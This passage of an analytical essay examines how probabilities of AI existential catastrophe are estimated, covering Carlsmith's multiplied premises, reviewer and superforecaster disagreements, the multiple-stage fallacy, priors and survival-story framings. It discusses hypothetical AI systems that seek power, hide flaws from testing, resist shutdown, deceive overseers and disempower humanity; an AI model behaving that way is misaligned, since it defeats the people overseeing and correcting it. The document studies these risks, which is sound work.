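Joseph Carlsmith (2021) multiplied the probabilities of his own premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote while working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. All the premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold.

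1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65 percent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
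5. This will grow until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity (40 percent).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, which is roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach (95 percent).

The product is 5.1 percent, which he rounds to 5.

His reasons for doubt differ from premise to premise. On the second, he thought that collections of specialised systems might do the work that people expect to require a planning agent. On the third, he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment, unless a system actively hid them, which he called a fairly specific behaviour. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the disempowerment of everyone. Each of his six probabilities is at least 40 percent, but their product is 5 percent.

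He also reported that the result was unstable. The product ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent when he tried low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. He didn't say there which premises had changed, but the rise didn't require a large change in any of them. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would have taken the product from 5 to 12 percent.

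Similarly, a reader who now considers the first two premises settled and keeps Carlsmith's other figures would get about 10 percent. His conclusion is moderate in the sense used here and remains so under many small revisions, but the number can easily double.

### Where the reviewers parted

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review the draft and give their own probabilities. The overall estimates in Carlsmith's collection, *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, differ by a factor of nearly four million, from 0.00002 percent, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 percent, by Nate Soares.

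The reviewers were not a representative sample of experts. Open Philanthropy approached some of them because it expected them to disagree with the report, others came through a note to a research institute in Oxford, and few were mainstream machine-learning researchers. But they had all read the same argument, and its explicit premises make it possible to see where they disagreed. Thorstad and Soares gave similar estimates that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, at 75 and 85 percent. On the difficulty of alignment, Thorstad gave 0.1 percent and Soares gave 95 percent to a similar premise, so a debate between them about the speed of AI progress would do little to resolve their disagreement.

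Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Carlsmith (2023) reported their median answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The medians were higher than his own estimates for the first three premises and much lower for the last three. The table compares these medians, in percentages, with the estimates of Carlsmith and two of the earlier reviewers, the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo.

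| | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65 | 30 | 77 | 80 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40 | 15 | 75 | 58 |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 50 | 90 | 25 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40 | 30 | 95 | 5 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95 | 75 | 98 | 40 |
| Product of the six | 5 | 0.4 | 44 | 0.2 |
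| Overall figure given or expected | 5 | about 2 | 65 | 1 |

The last two rows match only for Carlsmith, who took his overall figure from the product. Garfinkel was surprised that his own answers implied only 0.4 percent, since he would have predicted a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's overall figure was well above his product.

Some of these mismatches could arise without inconsistent reasoning. Kokotajlo's 65 percent may include disasters that don't fit the six premises. The superforecasters' figures are medians, and the median answer to each question can come from a different person, so their product needn't match the median overall estimate even if every forecaster was consistent. But all three mismatches go in the direction that critics of this style of reasoning had predicted.

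### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls the suspected error the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. The worry is that this method would make almost any outcome look unlikely, including ones that later happen.

His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Silver wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to get through six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention. He gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each. Multiplying six 50 percent chances gives about 1.6 percent, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at 2 percent. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance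 of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75 percent chance of winning the nomination, and he won it. Business Insider quotes Silver's own verdict in its headline, *NATE SILVER: 'We basically got the Republican race wrong'*.

One upset doesn't show that 2 percent was a foolish estimate in August, because things with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. Arbital's narrower criticism is that Silver probably misjudged the later stages, because he didn't imagine what he would believe about Trump after watching him win four times.

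Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Trump is a weak candidate, with a 50 percent chance of passing each of six stages, and a 10 percent chance that he is a strong one, with a 90 percent chance of passing each. The forecaster's figure for the first stage is then 54 percent. Using 54 percent for every stage gives a 2.5 percent chance that he passes all six. The correct answer is 6.7 percent, because each win makes it more likely that he is a strong candidate. After four wins, the forecaster should give him a 55 percent chance of passing both remaining stages.

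The steps in arguments about AI also share causes. If AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage, companies and governments would probably have ignored a series of warnings first. They would then look less competent than they do now, and disempowerment should look more likely. Carlsmith considered this and wrote that things would look dire at that point, though he still gave the next step only a 40 percent chance. It is hard to tell whether he adjusted enough, because nobody has seen that world.

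People also avoid extreme probabilities. A commenter on Carlsmith's reviews pointed out that anyone could add dozens of conditions, such as that the vacuum of space has not decayed. If people are too modest to go above 99 percent on any of these, ten of them lower the final probability by about a tenth. Leaving a condition out amounts to giving it 100 percent, but nobody objects to that. A motivated sceptic can therefore lower the result by listing more conditions.

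Yudkowsky said he had never used the method and advised others not to use it either.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defended a post in which he had estimated the chance that cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. Yudkowsky had called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in the post explained. For example, he gave little weight to the possibility that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would very likely have cheap, powerful computers. He had also looked for other ways cryonics could work and found only ones he thought very improbable. He added that he had wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if his estimate had come out above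 a threshold he had set in advance.

He admitted that his first attempt had a version of the problem, with so many categories for "other" failures that they added up to 75 percent. But he thought the approach was good in general. Businesses regularly estimate what share of visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates at each step, and he said this works much better than guessing the final figure. The comparison makes forecasts about AI look a little more reliable than they are, since a business can measure each rate on thousands of visitors.

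Kaufman is right about the arithmetic, because the product rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The mistakes are in what people multiply. They may fail to condition each probability on the earlier stages, or they may treat an optional stage as required. Silver's endgame stage was optional, because Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid a fight at the convention.

Some stages in Carlsmith's premises are optional too. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy ones that didn't look attractive. He thought this justified adding perhaps a percentage point or two. Another commenter was more worried about the word "deployed". Programmers test software hundreds of times before they deploy it, often on machines with few safeguards, so a dangerous system could do harm during testing.

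To check for the fallacy, Carlsmith redid the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to just under 5 percent. This is a weak check, since he already knew the answer from the longer version and was trying to be consistent. Giving the long version to one group of people and the short version to another would be more informative. Carlsmith also made the fair point that a direct guess at the final probability depends on just as many things going a certain way, and that they are easier to overlook when nobody has written them down.

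### Lists of alternative routes

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, meaning that its conclusion depends on every one of several premises holding. Some of his critics thought it should be disjunctive, with a conclusion that follows if any one of several routes holds. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith as its example of a conjunctive model and Soares as its example of a disjunctive one. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) called the report clear and well reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent, but thought that number "much too low".

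Eli Lifland (2022), in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, similarly objected that the report focuses on how humanity might fall into catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He suspected that this framing leads people to give lower estimates of the risk.

But a list of routes can mislead in the other direction. Suppose someone names ten ways AI could cause an extreme outcome and gives each a 10 percent chance. If the routes are independent, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance of an extreme outcome is about 65 percent. If the routes all depend on the same conditions, so that either all of them are open or none is, the chance is only 10 percent. The list doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

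Suppose that the chance of disaster by each of ten routes depends on whether alignment is easy, and that there is a 50 percent chance that it is. If alignment is easy, each route has a 1 percent chance of leading to disaster. If it is hard, each has a 19 percent chance. The average is still 10 percent per route, but the probability of disaster by at least one route is 49 percent, instead of the 65 percent it would be if the routes were independent.

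Reluctance to use extreme probabilities is also a problem here. People who don't like to call anything less than 10 percent likely will get a 65 percent chance of doom from ten independent routes to it. If the right figure for each route was 1 percent, the correct total was just under 10 percent. The same objection applies to anyone who argues for doom by listing all the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Writers of such lists often call the case "disjunctive" without giving figures, so critics can't dispute the numbers as they can with the factors Carlsmith multiplies.

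### What remains if the argument fails

A reader who has worked out how probable an argument makes its conclusion also needs to allow for the possibility that the argument is wrong because of a mistaken calculation or a false assumption that nobody noticed.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to do this for scientific estimates of catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound, meaning here that it has no serious flaw in its theory, its model or its calculations. An expert who calculates the risk gives us only P(X|A). The probability we want is

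P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we put the chance of the catastrophe at one in a thousand. The formula then gives a total risk of just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

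One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and serious flaws usually don't lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors.

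They were interested in very low estimates, but they note that very high ones have the same problem in reverse. Suppose human extinction is 99 percent likely if an argument is sound. A reader who sees a 10 percent chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and who would put extinction at 5 percent if it were, should arrive at an overall estimate just under 90 percent. Arguments about machines that don't exist yet probably have serious flaws more than 10 percent of the time.

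The formula also shows what to do when an argument collapses. Suppose a reader starts with a 5 percent credence in an extreme outcome. This is their prior, the credence they held before considering the argument. They then read an argument that would make the outcome 90 percent likely if it was sound, and they give it a 40 percent chance of being sound. If it is unsound, they think it tells them nothing, so they would stay at 5 percent. Their new credence is

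0.9 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39.

A week later, a friend shows the reader that a central term changes its meaning halfway through the argument. The probability that the argument is sound drops to zero, and by the formula the reader's credence in the outcome falls from 39 percent to 5 percent. It would fall to zero only if the reader believed that the outcome was impossible unless this argument was right, and the friend has given them no reason to believe that.

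It would be different if the friend had shown that one of the premises was false. If they had convinced the reader that nobody could build an AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, that would refute Dung's first premise and also rule out his conclusion, so the reader's credence in disempowerment by that date should fall almost to zero, well below the prior. Refuting his third premise would lower their credence less, because even if every powerful AI had exactly the goals its developers intended, a developer could deliberately use one to take power from everyone else.

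## Which side carries the burden of proof

A reader who rejects an argument for doom goes back to the probability they gave doom before hearing it. If one reader started at 0.1 percent and another at 10 percent, they will still hold very different views after both reject the argument. Much of the disagreement over the burden of proof is about what that starting probability should be.

The side that carries the burden of proof must supply reasons for its position, and if it doesn't, the other side's position stands. In a criminal court the prosecution carries the burden, so a defendant goes free if the prosecution fails to prove its case, even if the jury thinks he probably did it. Courts have this rule because they have to reach a verdict and consider convicting an innocent person worse than acquitting a guilty one. The question of who must prove safety before a system is built is similar,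 since it is also about what to permit. But someone who only wants to know how likely extinction is doesn't have to reach a verdict, and keeps their prior probability unless given a good reason to change it.

### Extraordinary claims

Many critics think the burden obviously falls on the people who predict doom. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published by his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. He complained that the main answer he got was that nobody can prove doom won't happen. If so, it was a bad answer, because nobody can prove that Mars won't invade either. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason magazine's review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, calls their thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and says they offer thought experiments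 instead.

Bayes' theorem gives this maxim an exact form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a 10 percent credence is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A reader who starts at 10 percent needs a ratio of 9 to reach even odds, or 50 percent. A reader who starts at 0.1 percent, or odds of 1 to 999, needs a ratio of 999. If both see evidence with a ratio of 9, the first ends up at 50 percent and the second at 0.9 percent, so they can agree about the evidence and still find each other's conclusions absurd.

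Suppose that laboratories would report a model resisting shutdown in 90 percent of the worlds that are heading for disaster and in 30 percent of the others, so that such a report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Two independent reports would raise the first reader's probability of disaster to 50 percent, but the second reader would need seven to reach that level. Reports from the same few laboratories, using similar models, would not be independent, so even seven might not be enough.

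But extraordinary evidence can come from an ordinary source. A particular lottery ticket may have a one in ten million chance of winning, yet most people believe the newspaper when it prints the winning number. A mistaken newspaper could print any of millions of wrong numbers, so it is very unlikely to print this one unless it won, which makes the likelihood ratio enormous. Arguments for AI doom can't provide such strong evidence, because clever people could write persuasive ones whether or not doom was coming.

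### Choosing a comparison class

A prior of 0.1 percent needs a basis, and people usually base a prior on how often similar claims turn out to be true. That frequency depends heavily on which claims they count as similar.

**Past predictions of doom.** People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it is still here. After *n* failed predictions and no successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of being right. A reader who counts a thousand failures would start at about 0.1 percent. This reference class accounts for how easily people come to believe they are living in the last days. But nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of extinction, so survivors would find only failed predictions however great the danger had been. Using this class also means treating a prophecy from scripture and an argument about machines as the same kind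 of evidence.

**New technologies.** On the website of his firm, a16z, Andreessen ranks AI with electricity and microchips, or probably above them. *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023) suggests the industrial revolution as a model, with AI that would have looked like magic to earlier generations but doesn't change life faster than people can adapt. New technologies have a long record, and companies do develop and sell AI much as they do other products. But electricity doesn't pursue goals, so this record is little evidence about AI if the worry is about machines that plan. *Reason* offers better examples in markets and farming, which people have relied on for centuries without fully understanding them. Markets do steer resources, but they work through the choices of people, who would notice if they were running out of food.

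One possible reference class for advanced AI is the arrival of a more capable species. Humans drove many other species to extinction, often without meaning to. This comparison concerns the feature of AI that worries people most, a large difference in ability. But it relies heavily on a single case, and the animals that humans displaced didn't design humans, test them or choose which ones to keep. Plenty of species, such as rats and chickens, have become more numerous because of humans. The comparison also assumes that AI will resemble a competitor with its own interests, which is a large part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

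A reader can combine several classes instead of choosing one. Suppose they give 50 percent of the weight to past doom predictions, with a prior of 0.1 percent; 40 percent to new technologies, with a prior of 1 percent; and 10 percent to the comparison with a new species, with a prior of 30 percent. The weighted average is about 3.5 percent, and 3 points of that come from the species comparison, the class they trust least. So to keep a prior of 0.1 percent, a reader has to be almost certain that the species comparison is irrelevant. This method is also easy to abuse, because anyone can invent a frightening class and ask for a tenth of the weight. These figures are illustrative, and there is no agreed way to set the weights.

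### Karnofsky's starting points

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, compared several priors for a different claim, that AI would become able to automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance of this at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

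Many people find this too wild to believe, as Karnofsky did at first. He thinks the reaction usually amounts to a prior, meaning a simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim seem very unlikely. For example, when a founder says their startup will be the next Google, listeners think of all the startups that weren't, and the founder has to explain what makes this one different.

One such prior is based on how many centuries humans have existed, which is between 500 and 50,000 depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that this century is the most important one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky had put the chance at 15 to 30 percent. He replied that if humanity spreads through the galaxy in the next 100,000 years, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important for that outcome. He admitted that this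 was still about a hundred times lower than his estimate. To get from there to 15 percent, he would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 176. He pointed to signs that this century is unusual, such as the fact that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

Another prior is based almost entirely on how long people have been trying to build AGI, how much effort they have made, and the fact that they haven't yet succeeded. Research began in earnest only in 1956 and investment was growing quickly, so the next few decades would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. An Open Philanthropy report used this approach and gave a best guess of 20 percent for AGI by 2100. Raising that to Karnofsky's two thirds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 8.

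Karnofsky also considered the objection that enthusiasts have always said human-level AI is close. A review of past forecasts found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The record therefore contains only one clear period of excessive optimism. Steady economic growth over the last 200 years counts against a sudden transformation, but growth accelerated over the longer run of history, so Karnofsky thought that either continued steady growth or a sudden transformation was possible.

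His more general complaint is that many of these priors would mislead the people who needed to know. Some people presumably do live in the most important century, and they would conclude that they don't if they dismissed every claim that sounds wild or lacks an expert consensus. This is a good reason not to let a prior settle the question, but not a reason to think any particular wild claim is true, since people in all the other centuries would be right to dismiss it.

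Karnofsky's essay makes the first premises of an argument like Dung's easier to accept, but the premises about misalignment and defeat need separate priors. Someone can accept a two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century and still think humanity will almost certainly remain in charge.

### Asking what would save humanity

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must expect one of these to be false, so they ask which one, and why. "Destroy" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover AI that governs but leaves people to run their own lives, which this report would count as an extreme outcome if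 it were permanent.

They describe four survival stories and object to each.

In the "technical plateau" story, the science of building powerful AI proves too hard. Defenders of this story say that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that training data will run out. Cappelen and colleagues think such obstacles might delay powerful AI by decades but are unlikely to stop it for millennia. They add that AI may help to improve AI, and that disaster wouldn't require superintelligence. Millions of systems with roughly human abilities, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, might be enough.

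AI could reach a cultural plateau if humanity banned the research. But there is no consensus that AI is an existential threat, the rewards for building it are large, and if one country or company stops, its rivals may continue. An accident might change people's minds, as the *Hindenburg* disaster did with airships, but car accidents kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned cars. To lead to a ban, an accident would have to be clearly caused by AI and hard to blame on a feature that engineers could fix.

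**Alignment** here requires only that powerful systems not have the goal of destroying humanity, so indifference would be enough. But companies want AI workers that promote one firm's interests against another's, and even an indifferent system may compete with people for resources or resist their control. If a system did leave for space without harming anyone, the laboratory that built it would build a more useful one.

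Oversight requires people to reliably detect and disable dangerous systems, but safeguards depend on fallible parts, such as a tired supervisor or a switch that might not work. New abilities will sometimes arrive before the defences against them. If the safeguards work well, developers will be tempted to use the extra safety to build something more powerful.

The objection to oversight depends on a horizon of several thousand years. If oversight has a 0.1 percent chance of failing disastrously each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one failure is about 95 percent over 3,000 years but less than 10 percent over a century. A reader concerned with this century can therefore accept the objection and still think oversight will probably work. Cappelen and colleagues use the same long horizon in their reply to Rory Svarc, a critic who defended the alignment story. They point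 out that over thousands of years even nation-states pose serious risks of catastrophe.

They treat the stories as four layers of protection. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of working, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance of working, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. The table gives the percentages for their other examples, which fall outside or between these two.

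| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Moderate optimist | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 6.25 |
| Alignment fan | 10 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 21.6 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 47.9 |
| Pessimist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 65.6 |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable and the risk is at least 5 percent. By their calculation, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance leaves a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk of destruction to 5 percent, that person must be at least 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight will work.

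This is a useful challenge to sceptics who have only criticised other people's arguments. If they expect survival, it is fair to ask how they expect it to happen. But asking how we would survive, rather than how we would be destroyed, doesn't change the probabilities. Destruction still needs four things to go wrong, and denying any of Dung's premises gives a survival story. The 50 percent for each layer is what people tend to say when they have heard a story and an objection and don't know what to think, so it isn't a measurement either. There may also be ways to survive that aren't on the list, and each would lower the total probability of destruction.

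### Conditions for survival and routes to ruin

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent. He argued that humanity survives only if people find a way to deploy AGI that prevents the world's destruction, solve the technical problem of alignment, and run the organisations involved well enough to use the solution. If these three conditions are independent and each has a 50 percent chance of being met, the chance of survival is 12.5 percent. Cappelen and colleagues get a survival chance of nearly 94 percent when they assign 50 percent to each of their four layers.

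The difference comes from whether one success is enough or all of them are necessary. But the two arguments are partly compatible. *AI Survival Stories* says the alignment layer works only if every sufficiently powerful system has tolerable goals, which a technical solution wouldn't achieve if one laboratory ignored it. Soares's three conditions could therefore all be requirements for that single layer, and at 50 percent each they would cut its chance of working from 50 to 12.5 percent. With the other three layers unchanged, the risk of destruction would rise from about 6 to about 11 percent. To reach 90 percent, Soares also needs the other layers to be very weak.

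He acknowledges that his conditions aren't independent, since a society competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. He remains pessimistic because he has a low opinion of humanity's competence, and a reader with a higher opinion of it should give a lower estimate of the risk.

Most events can be seen as conjunctive, because they need several conditions at once, or as disjunctive, because they can happen in several ways. A house fire sounds unlikely if we list the fuel, oxygen and heat it needs, but likely if we list the possible sources of heat, such as a candle, a cooker or a faulty wire. Similarly, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from MIRI, says that one of its premises, that scientifically capable AI could quickly outperform humans, is disjunctive, because speed or mathematical ability alone might be enough. The overall argument still needs that premise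 and several others.

If disaster requires both A and B, then survival requires only that A or B fail. Every conjunctive account of doom is therefore also a disjunctive account of survival, and vice versa. People tend to treat one outcome as the default and list what would have to happen to prevent it. Someone who thinks AI will be safe unless people make serious mistakes lists the mistakes, while someone who thinks it will be deadly unless people take great care lists the precautions. Their choice of framing is not evidence of which of them is right about how much care AI needs.

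A list of routes to disaster has the same limitation. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts every possible killing of nearly all humans by who intended it: states, institutions, individuals, AI itself, or nobody. In its story about unintended killing, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy, until solar panels replace farmland and most people starve. In another story, automated drone fleets respond to each border violation with a larger one until the war kills almost everyone.

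The five categories cover every case, and Critch and Tsimerman put each scenario in the first category that fits, so none overlap. A reader can therefore add up the probabilities, and 1 percent for each category gives 5 percent in total. But having five categories is not evidence that 1 percent is right for each. Someone could also sort every possible death by meteorite into five categories. Critch and Tsimerman present their stories as possibilities that people can work to avoid, mainly to answer those who ask how AI could kill everyone.

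The probabilities also affect each other, because success against one danger can make another more likely. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to powerful models may reduce some dangers but make it easier for a few people to concentrate power. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040.

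### How splitting an event changes the estimate

Detailed lists may also change people's estimates without giving them new information. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describes the same event as "death from an accident", but people tend to judge the longer description more likely. Tversky and Koehler call this kind of listing "unpacking". In their experiments, unpacking a hypothesis raised its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowered it.

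Tversky and Koehler tested the possibility that people take a detailed list as a hint that the researcher considers those items important. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit gives no hint about family size, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

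Experience doesn't reliably protect people from the effect. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced staff at large international accounting firms judged how likely hypotheses about an audit client were to be true. Splitting one hypothesis into four that together meant the same thing more than doubled its perceived likelihood.

A person who reads five vivid stories about how AI might kill everyone will probably give a higher estimate than someone who hears only the word "extinction". At least one of the two estimates must be wrong, but it may be the lower one, because a list can remind people of real possibilities they had overlooked. The effect also sometimes runs the other way. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports some judgments in which the probabilities of the parts added up to less than the probability of the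 whole, so there is no standard amount to subtract from the higher estimate.

*AI Survival Stories* describes several ways humanity could survive, which by itself should make doom seem less likely, but it follows each story with reasons to doubt it. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers remember the stories or the objections.

### Estimating the question both ways

A reader can check their own estimate by working it out both ways. They first list the steps that would have to happen for disaster and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. A few days later, without looking at those numbers, they assign a probability to each way humanity might survive, including a category for any they haven't thought of, and see how much of the 100 percent is left for disaster.

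Suppose that on the first day a reader gives an 80 percent chance that someone builds AI capable of overpowering humanity, a 40 percent chance that such an AI is misaligned, and a 50 percent chance that a misaligned one succeeds. Multiplying these gives a 16 percent chance of disaster. When they return, they instead estimate the chances of avoiding disaster. They give a 10 percent chance that nobody builds such AI, 25 percent that people build it with safe goals, and 15 percent that people contain a misaligned system or survive some other way. This leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster.

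Putting both sets of answers in the same form is better than splitting the difference at 33 percent, which would hide the reason for the mismatch. The second set implies a 90 percent chance that someone builds such AI. The AI has safe goals in only 25 of those 90 percentage points, so the chance that it is misaligned, if built, is about 72 percent, up from 40 on the first day. The chance that a misaligned system succeeds has also risen, from 50 to 77 percent, but the change on alignment raises the total most.

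The reader can now consider why their two answers differ. Perhaps they first imagined one laboratory testing a system carefully, and later imagined dozens of laboratories in a hurry. They can look for evidence about which picture is more realistic and revise the answer that relied on the other. If they can't decide, they should report a range of 16 to 50 percent, not just the end that suits their side. Even if the two answers agree, both may be wrong, because someone who knows little about alignment will write both lists with the same gaps in their knowledge.

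## What formal proofs and models can settle

The probabilities in the last two sections came from people's judgment, which can shift with the wording of a question. Some critics therefore want the case for extreme AI risk made the way other sciences would make it, with explicit models that outsiders can inspect and test.

### Cowen's demand and Alexander's reply

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk that people who expect AI to destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case, according to the episode description quoted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023). A forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, quotes him in more detail. Cowen had asked many well-informed people whether there was any "actual mathematical model of this process of how the world is supposed to end". COVID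 and climate change have many models, and people can judge their assumptions and compare their results with data. For AI, he said, about 20 years of serious discussion had not produced one. He invited those worried about AI to join "the discourse of science", which in most fields also means getting a paper past expert reviewers.

Cowen had made a similar complaint in April about a paper claiming that natural selection favours AI over humans. New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) reports that he titled his post "Does natural selection favor AIs over humans? Model this!" and could not understand why the paper's author found the argument so strong.

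Some models had been produced, so it was an exaggeration to say that there were none. Carlsmith's is a simple one that multiplies six probabilities. A commenter on the forum post offered it, but doubted that Cowen would like it. The probabilities are Carlsmith's own judgments, and it is hard to see what data could show that a premise he put at 40 percent should have been at 20. Another commenter built a small simulation in which alignment improved at first, then collapsed once AI systems became better at deceiving people than people were at overseeing them. The commenter sent it to Cowen, and the two agreed that it was cool but wasn't evidence.

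Anyone can write equations in which humanity either loses or survives. Epidemic models are more useful because they can be checked against new case counts, which the bad models fail to predict. So the important part of Cowen's demand is the data, which will be hard to supply for an event that has never happened. A third commenter thought any mathematical model at this stage would be a pretence of knowledge.

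Cowen made his best-known argument against the worriers earlier, and it didn't involve models. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely, and concluded that "we should take the plunge". He still supported alignment work and had funded some of it.

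The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen's post in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander found three candidates for a better argument in the post and tested them on an imaginary case in which a 100-mile-long alien starship is approaching Earth.

One argument for a low probability is that things very rarely kill humanity, so a high one would need strong evidence. But there is no base rate for alien starships, and Alexander thought that finding one for AI was as hard as any other way of approaching the question. A second argument is that extinction has a 1 percent chance because it is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes. The aliens could indeed be missionaries, or scientists, or in need of uranium, but adding harmless possibilities to the list doesn't make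 the ship any safer. A third argument is that a scenario nobody has proved has a probability of zero. Alexander compared this to doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people when nobody had studied whether it did.

Alexander is right that ignorance is no reason to feel safe, and the same reply works against anyone who infers safety from the lack of a model. But he was answering the March post, which doesn't ask for models, so Cowen's request for one still stands. The reply makes that request more pressing, because Alexander put the chance of extinction at 33 percent without showing how he got there. He also wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it 50 percent. That can't be right in general, because "AI kills everyone", "AI leaves people alive but powerless" and "people stay in charge" can't all have a 50 percent chance.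 It's reasonable for Cowen to ask what determines the number.

Cowen suggested that destruction is easier to describe than survival, so people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism. Alexander didn't answer this either, and the experiments on detailed lists give it some support.

### A proof about keeping options open

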